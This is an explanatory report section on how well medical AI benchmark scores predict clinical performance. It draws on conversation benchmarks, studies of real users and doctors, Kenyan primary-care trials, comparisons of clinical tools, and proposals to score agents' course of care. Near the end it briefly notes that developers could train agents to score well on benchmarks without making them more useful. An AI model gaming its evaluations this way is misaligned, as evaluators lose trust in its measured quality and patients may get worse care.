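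## Do benchmark scores predict how a model performs in clinical use?

Even the highest tier of a benchmark differs from clinical practice in three ways. The patient records in the benchmark already contain most of the information a model needs, but in a clinic someone has to ask the questions and order the tests. A doctor or patient then decides what to do with the model's answer. Finally, an answer can match the answer key without improving the patient's health.

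### Gathering the information

The older models tested by Hager and colleagues lost 11 to 13 points when they had to request findings from a record. In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (2025), Johri, Jeong and colleagues measured the loss when models had to get the information from a patient. Their framework, CRAFT-MD, turned 2,000 vignettes, most of them from MedQA, into conversations. A language model played the patient and answered in lay terms from the vignette, while the model under test asked questions until it was ready to name a diagnosis.

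| Model | Vignette, with options | Conversation, with options | Vignette, no options | Conversation, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 62.7% | 48.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7% | 46.7% | 37.5% | 16.9% |
| Mistral-v2-7b | 63.7% | 42.6% | 22.2% | 6.6% |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 39.5% | 31.9% | 16.9% | 6.6% |

A model that has to gather facts through conversation may fail to obtain the important ones, or it may obtain them and fail to connect them across a long dialogue. To tell these failures apart, Johri and colleagues condensed each conversation into a single vignette-like paragraph. On questions with answer options, GPT-4 recovered only 4 of the 19 points it had lost in conversation, and on questions without them, 1 of 22. Most of the loss therefore probably came from facts that never came up in the conversation.

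Those models are long out of date, but newer models' scores drop even more on a harder test. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It then has up to 50 turns to question a simulated patient, who answers only what the model asks, or to request examinations and tests. For comparison, the same model also diagnoses each case from the patient's full story and every test result. In a further experiment, each model diagnosed the cases from conversations conducted by GLM 5.3 Flash, the most successful interviewer. The scores, published in November 2026, count partly correct diagnoses as correct.

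| Model | Full case | Own conversation | GLM's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

Scores on the full cases roughly predict the conversation scores. The rank correlation is 0.79, mainly because the four stronger models score above the three weaker ones on both measures. Among the stronger models the prediction is poor, since GPT-6 Luna came first on full cases and third in conversation.

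Ravenda and colleagues attribute most of the loss to poor questioning, because the three weakest models gained 19 to 24 points when they worked from GLM's conversations. But those conversations also included GLM's written readings of the scans and other images, so the weaker models received some interpretation along with the facts. Models may also do worse because they no longer see which tests the treating doctors chose, which is itself a clue. Asking more questions did not solve the problem, since GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 both used nearly all 50 turns but differed in accuracy by more than 20 points.

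Training may reduce the loss. *ResidencyRL* (2026) trained a model in simulated clinical encounters and tested it on conversations from another benchmark, AgentClinic. Accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on cases based on MedQA exam questions and from 53.5% to 60.0% on cases based on MIMIC-IV hospital records. With about 200 cases in each set, the 95% intervals overlap. The model scored at least 25 points lower on the hospital cases both before and after training, so turning exam questions into conversations doesn't make them equivalent to cases from real patients.

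### When people use the answers

Simulated patients may also be a poor substitute for people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants listed the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The team randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or the source they would normally consult, usually an internet search.

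When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

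The transcripts show failures at two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users then left about half of the correct suggestions out of their final lists. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The users' final lists were only slightly better, at 39%, so users evidently found it hard to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

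Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and found little correlation between the scores and how users fared. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. Simulated participants did better than real ones, and their results correlated only weakly with those of real participants. The participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. Still, a conversational benchmark such as CRAFT-MD has the same weakness if its simulated patient communicates better than real patients do.

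Doctors don't always benefit from a model's suggestions, even though they are better placed to judge them. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists three studies that measured doctors alone, doctors with a model and the model alone: Goh et al. (2024), Goh et al. (2025) and McDuff et al. (2025).

| Study | Task | Model | Doctors alone | Doctors with model | Model alone |
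|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2024 | 50 doctors, diagnosis in six vignettes | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh, 2025 | 92 doctors, management in five vignettes | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff, 2025 | 20 doctors, possible diagnoses in 302 published cases | PaLM 2, fine-tuned | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In the 2024 trial, doctors with GPT-4 closed about a tenth of the gap between their own scores and the model's. The figure was about nine-tenths in the 2025 trial of management and about half in McDuff's study. A model's own score is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help a doctor, even on the same cases.

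Evidence of this kind is scarce for single diseases. Zeng and colleagues compared models with clinicians on early colorectal cancer, but did not compare clinicians with and without a model. Some randomised trials cover a single specialty. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports a benefit for students, and *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested assisted diagnosis of kidney disease. Both trials concern diagnosis, whereas the top tier of a disease benchmark mostly tests treatment.

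### Vignettes and patients in Kenya

In Kenya, unusually, vignette scores can be compared with results in clinics because overlapping teams of researchers studied both. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used 507 vignettes written by Kenyan nurses. GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma answered them in July and August 2025. So did 51 Kenyan doctors, more than half of whom had less than a year's experience. Six family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them.

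| Aspect (5 is best) | Doctors | Range of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Leaving out nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Limited severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Leaving out irrelevant material | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

The models outscored the doctors in nine of eleven aspects, but the two groups had different tasks. The doctors wrote by hand, as if advising a nurse who already knew the basics. The prompt told each model to act as a professor of primary healthcare and draw on local guidelines. The doctors' answers had a median of 100 words, compared with 377 to 1,015 for the models, so the models had much more room for the details raters looked for. Agreement between raters was also poor, with kappas from −0.10 to 0.55. Mwaniki and colleagues caution that a low score may reflect sensible, practical advice.

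*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers in Kenya. Clinical officers train for a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. About half of those in the trial had AI Consult, an assistant that used a language model to comment on their notes as they wrote them. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

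Reviewers of 2,000 visits found that clinical officers with the assistant had 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Patients' outcomes did not clearly improve. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the assisted group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the unassisted group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, favouring the assistant, but the 95% interval (0.55 to 1.08) included no difference. The adjustment reversed the direction of the raw difference, presumably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The busiest clinic had 1,088 assisted patients and 401 unassisted ones.

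The vignettes were thus a fair guide to the quality of the written plans but not to patients' health. This comparison tests prediction only loosely, since the vignette study used doctors and may have used different models. With a failure rate of 2%, even perfect advice could have prevented only about 20 failures per 1,000 patients. Clinical officers also often did not fully follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the officers followed only 19.5% in full and 57.3% in part.

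*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an earlier review of a similar system, found harms and benefits that a benchmark scoring only agreement with guidelines would have missed. Physicians examined 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics, dating from July to September 2024. The model's management guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of the records, but it included a harmful recommendation in 115 (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. In 118 cases, the tool helped clinicians remove all the risk from their first drafts.

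### General models and specialised clinical tools

Two studies from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether doctors get better answers from general models or from tools made for clinicians. Vishwanath and colleagues compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, reports that the general models led on all three tests. On 500 MedQA questions, the general models scored 90.2% to 97.4%, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenEvidence first.

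| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' real questions | 100, put to a GPT service at the hospital system NYU Langone | 620, put to OpenEvidence |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Graders | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched to questions by specialty |
| Method | Rate each answer from 1 to 4 | Choose the better of two answers |
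| Result | General models 3.52–3.62, OpenEvidence 3.24 | OpenEvidence won on accuracy 25 percentage points more often than it lost |

Each set of real questions came from users of one kind of tool, and that kind of tool did better. Doctors may take different questions to a chatbot than to a reference service, so each result could be right for that tool's users. But the choice of questions can't fully explain the disagreement, because the studies also disagree on HealthBench. Vishwanath's team used a panel of AI models as graders, and GPT-5.2 scored 88.0 points to OpenEvidence's 62.6, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026). When Feng and colleagues asked physicians to compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence again did better, by 14 points on accuracy.

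Replacing physicians with AI graders doesn't seem to explain the reversal either. The LLM judges that Feng's team tried on the real questions generally ranked the same system first as physicians did, although they ordered the others differently. The remaining possible explanations are the grading method, the prompts and the product versions. A rubric gives an answer credit for containing listed points, while a doctor comparing two answers can favour the one that is easier to use or better sourced. Length also mattered. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons and lost on accuracy more often than it won, but it roughly broke even when its answer was longer.

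Both studies face questions about conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence helped plan Feng's data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians, though none of the authors works for the company and they analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians invited completed the survey. Among those without an OpenEvidence account, the system still led by 23 points on accuracy. The company accuses Vishwanath's team of seeking access to its system for a competing product. Eric Oermann, one of that study's authors, told Spichak that the team had disclosed its relevant interests and stands by the results. Neither study followed any patients, so they don't show which tool leads to better care.

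### Scoring the course of care

Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, a perspective article in PLOS Medicine, argue for scoring everything a model does on the way to its answer. They are concerned with agents, which gather information, use tools and revise their plans as results arrive. Two agents may reach the same diagnosis, one through a sensible series of tests and the other through a needless invasive procedure, and a benchmark that checks only the diagnosis gives them equal credit. They propose three additional measures:

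- Action appropriateness is whether each step makes clinical sense at that point.
- Process safety is whether the agent avoids dangerous steps and omissions, such as recommending a drug without checking for contraindications.
- Resource stewardship is whether it avoids unnecessary tests, procedures, referrals and costs.

For the woman with colorectal cancer, an agent would do well if it found the old RAS report, noticed that NRAS was missing and asked the laboratory to test the stored tissue. An agent that ordered a new liver biopsy might get the same result and choose the same drug, but it would lose points for safety and resource use. Deducting these points could change the rankings in Hx2Dx, where GLM 5.3 Flash was the most accurate interviewer but also requested far more investigations than any other model. Separate safety scores also seem worthwhile because *Toward a test of medical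 AI superintelligence* notes that models' safety on NOHARM was only moderately correlated with their scores on existing benchmarks.

Since several courses of care may be acceptable, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues propose that panels of clinicians define a range of good practice and update it as the evidence changes. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and that developers could train agents to score well without making them more useful. The proposal mainly addresses the first gap, the gathering of information. Its measures still depend on clinicians' views of good care, and in the Kenyan trial, care improved by that standard without a clear change in patient outcomes.
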